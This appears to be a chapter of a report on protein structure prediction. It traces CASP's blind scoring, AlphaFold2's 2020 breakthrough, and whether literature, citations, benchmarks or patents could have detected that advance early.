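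## Protein structure prediction

The inventors themselves produced the test results that distinguished the transformer from capsule networks. Protein structure prediction has a stricter test, in which independent judges have scored methods every two years since 1994 on proteins whose structures were not yet public. The field therefore has a dated record of how good its best methods were.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps determine what the protein does. The order of the amino acids is cheap to read because DNA encodes it. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). They count about 130,000 unique published structures, fewer than one for every thousand known proteins. Researchers have spent half a century trying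 to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence instead.

### A blind test

In the early 1990s, many researchers thought they were close to solving protein structure prediction. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes reports of rapid progress that did not hold up in practical use. Some teams may have "predicted" structures they already knew. A scientometric method that looked for excitement in the literature could easily have detected a breakthrough that hadn't happened.

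The computational biologist John Moult and colleagues responded with a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Its organisers collect proteins whose structures other scientists have just solved, or are about to solve, but haven't made public. They release only the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to submit models, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures, without knowing which team sent which model.

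The main score is called GDT_TS:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

A model's score is the average of the percentages of its amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their experimental positions. A model with percentages of 40, 65, 85 and 98 scores 72. Random models score about 20, models with the right overall fold score above 50, and models that score above 90 are comparable in accuracy to experimental structures.

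The table shows the record of protein structure prediction. The hardest targets are proteins that don't resemble any with a known structure. Contact precision is the share of predicted contacts between amino acids that prove correct.

| Contest | Best contact precision | Best models for the hardest targets | Winning team's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Not available | Close to random | Not available |
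| 2002–2012 | Just over 20% | Little change | Mostly 40 or less |
| 2014 | 27% | Slight gain | Mostly 40 or less |
| 2016 | 47% | 53 | About 40 |
| 2018 | 70% | 66 | Nearly 60 |
| 2020 | About 70% | About 85 | Nearly 90 |

The last two columns differ partly because CASP takes the best model for each protein, whichever team submitted it, while Hill and Stein follow a single team.

### How the scores rose

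The first gains came from evolutionary data. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across related proteins are probably neighbours. Researchers had tried to use this clue since the 1990s, with poor results, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even when they are far apart. From around 2010, new statistical methods could separate direct links from indirect ones by considering all the pairs at once.

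Deep neural networks brought the next gain. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)—Round XIII*, explain that the networks treat the table of possible contacts as an image and learn from known structures how such images look. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, report that deep learning first appeared at CASP in 2012. According to the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who competed in the 2018 contest, a 2016 paper from Jinbo Xu's group made specialists take notice.

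DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered the CASP structure prediction contest in 2018 and won with AlphaFold. The program predicted how far apart each pair of amino acids was likely to be, then searched for the shape that best fitted those distances. It produced the best model for only about a third of the proteins, and several other groups had also improved greatly. Its successor in 2020, AlphaFold2, used attention, the mechanism behind the transformer, to choose which related sequences to draw on. DeepMind also trained it as one system, from the sequence to the finished shape.

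AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4. Other groups had a better model for only four proteins, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. But the rest of the field had also improved quickly, with automatic servers from other groups doing about as well in 2020 as the best models of any kind had in 2018.

### Recognition before publication

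The assessors knew of the breakthrough months before the public. At an online meeting in August 2020, one of them said that the anonymous group 427 had either nearly solved the folding problem or cheated. Lupas's laboratory could check because it had failed for almost ten years to work out the structure of a receptor protein from its own X-ray data, so nobody could have looked up the answer. With group 427's model, the laboratory solved the structure readily.

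CASP announced AlphaFold2's result on 30 November 2020, and Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* reported that the program had outperformed about 100 other teams. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020) judged that most people at the conference considered the problem solved for single protein chains, even though DeepMind's talk had explained very little about the method. The paper describing the method came out the following July.

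| Event or signal | Date | Compared with the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors discuss the anonymous models | August 2020 | About 3 months before |
| Main paper, code and first database of predictions | July 2021 | Almost 8 months after |
| First year-end citation map that could include the paper | End of 2021 | 13 months after |
| End of the window for the Leiden inflow rule | July 2024 | Almost 4 years after |
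| Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2's developers | October 2024 | Almost 4 years after |
| Five-year disruption index | July 2026 | More than 5 years after |

These are the earliest dates on which each method could have scored the main paper with complete data. The prize usually comes about twenty years after the work, but this one was awarded before anyone could calculate the paper's five-year disruption index.

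### What the literature showed beforehand

Citations to the AlphaFold2 paper couldn't have signaled the breakthrough in 2020, because the paper was published in 2021, but citations to earlier papers on co-evolution and deep learning might have. A fair test would rebuild the research clusters as they stood in 2017, for example, and check whether the one for protein structure prediction stood out from thousands of others.

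The available publication counts cover much more than protein structure prediction. *Application of artificial intelligence in life science* found 160 PubMed papers labelled as being about AI from 1990 and 17,998 from 2023, with a burst after 2018. That burst covers everything from genetics to medical imaging and began only after AlphaFold had won its first contest, so it couldn't have directed anyone to proteins.

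*Homology modeling in the time of collective and artificial intelligence*, a review published two weeks before the announcement, charted the yearly citations of the programs that had done best in 2018. The established programs I-TASSER and RaptorX were gaining the most, while the review described AlphaFold as emerging alongside another program, GALAXY. Ranking the programs by citation growth would have favored the wrong ones, because AlphaFold had entered its first contest only two years earlier and had had little time to collect citations.

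The number of competitors didn't indicate a breakthrough either. CASP had 98 research groups in 2018 and 97 in 2020. A method that looks for an influx of scientists into a topic would have found a stable community of specialists, even though one group had just become much better.

The relevant work was also scattered. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) traces it through a computational biology journal, a biology preprint posted a few weeks before the 2018 results, and an anonymous submission to a machine-learning conference. Papers published in such different places may cite different literature and end up in separate clusters. The leading groups competed with each other and worked largely in secret, so the literature lagged behind what they could do.

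Signs of crossover between structural biology and computer science came late. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* cites a 2024 finding that life science laboratories in this area responded to the first AlphaFold by hiring more computer scientists, but new staff don't appear in a citation database until they publish. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) compared joint papers by structural biologists and computer scientists against a 2019 baseline. It found no significant effect of AlphaFold in 2020, which it attributed to publication delays. The effect weakened from 2022 to 2024, probably because easier tools let biologists manage without a computer scientist. A detector that relied on joint papers would therefore have detected the change late and might then have mistaken it for a passing fashion.

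### Benchmark scores as an early signal

A shared benchmark, a fixed test applied to all competing methods, avoids most of the delays in citation data, because citations appear only after researchers read a paper, act on it and publish again. The CASP scores were ready within months, and the assessors measured accuracy directly instead of inferring it from other scientists' interest.

Outsiders could also have seen some warning in the scores at the end of 2016, when contact precision had almost doubled in two years and 26 methods beat the best one from 2014. That was two years before DeepMind's first entry and four years before AlphaFold2, but few outsiders noticed. AlQuraishi estimated that overall accuracy improved about as much between 2014 and 2016 as it did with AlphaFold in 2018, yet the earlier gain produced few if any headlines.

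However, the scores didn't show how soon the problem would be solved. In 2018, AlQuraishi extended the trend and suggested that the general shape of most proteins might be predictable in about four years if new ideas kept coming, and that the fine details might take another ten. DeepMind predicted both accurately in two years. AlQuraishi wrote afterwards that his forecast had been wrong, and Lupas and colleagues say nobody was prepared for the result.

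Benchmarks can raise false alarms too. Scores rose quickly in the first few contests, and someone who extended that trend in 2002 would have expected a solution within a few years. Overall progress then nearly stopped for more than a decade.

The choice of measure also matters. Contact precision was the best early indicator in 2016 and 2018, but it hardly changed in 2020. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, which measures it slightly differently, reports a change from 74.4% to 75.1%. An analyst who followed only contact precision would have concluded that the field had stalled, even though the accuracy of whole structures rose by about 30 points in the same contest. AlphaFold2 improved the structures without needing a better list of contacts.

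A more basic limit is that people build benchmarks only for goals they already consider important. Biologists had wanted to predict protein shapes for decades before CASP existed, so its results could show who had succeeded but not that the goal was worth pursuing. No one could have run a contest for CRISPR gene editing before 2012, because the technique didn't exist. Forecasting tournaments like SciCast have the same weakness, although a benchmark such as CASP would give them clear questions.

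The literature may have shown signs of progress before CASP scores did. The new statistical methods appeared around 2010 and 2011, but CASP recorded only a slight gain in 2014 and a clear one in 2016. Someone who noticed that researchers were combining growing sequence databases, better statistics and neural networks could have been about five years ahead of the scores. But papers from the early 1990s had also promised rapid progress, and only CASP showed that most of it wasn't real. A funder could use the literature to find a promising approach and the benchmark to check whether it worked.

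Models in the contest made little progress on predicting complexes of several proteins in 2020, but in 2022 their score for predicting the surfaces where the proteins meet almost doubled.

### How papers and patents followed

Scientists took up AlphaFold2 quickly. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, examined 245,396 entries in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. Of the structures deposited in 2024, 20.5% were linked to papers citing AlphaFold2. Uptake followed an S-shaped curve, and data from the first 18 months were enough to predict where it would level off. This result is useful for planning support for a new tool, but Sun and colleagues fitted the curve after uptake had levelled off, and the forecast can't be made until the tool is in use.

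Total citations are a less useful guide, because chains of citations grow so fast that they barely distinguish a Nobel-winning advance from other successful work. In *AI in Science*, a Google DeepMind-supported report for the Innovation Growth Lab, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) traced almost 681,000 papers that cite AlphaFold2 directly or through other papers. Most of them cite it indirectly, since Google DeepMind (2025) counts about 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold. The comparison groups, made up of other highly cited work in structural biology, led to between 525,000 and 612,000 papers.

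Patents were slower to appear, and by early 2025 Ampudia Vicente and Richardson could find only 100 that cited a paper directly referencing AlphaFold2. Papers linked to AlphaFold2 nevertheless received 36.8% more patent citations than ordinary structural biology papers and were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. The comparison matched researchers on their earlier publications, but more inventive or better-funded scientists may still have adopted the tool sooner.

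The same problem affects the report's finding that AlphaFold2 users submitted 45% to 49% more protein structures than comparable researchers. The users may have been more productive to begin with. Hill and Stein looked at the whole field and found that the rate of new experimental structures had hardly changed since 2021, and that the number of papers reporting such experiments was also steady. Because these totals were flat, a method that flags fast-growing topics could have missed the breakthrough if applied to experimental structural biology, even after it happened.

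After AlphaFold2 arrived, scientists changed what they chose to study. Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins whose shape AlphaFold2 revealed for the first time. Basic research on the second group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the first. Sun and colleagues found a similar shift in the Protein Data Bank, where the share of new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold2 arrived.

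Hill and Stein looked at the three years after the release and found no increase in publicly reported early tests of possible drugs on the newly predicted proteins. Their estimates are noisy, and pharmaceutical companies keep much of this testing private.
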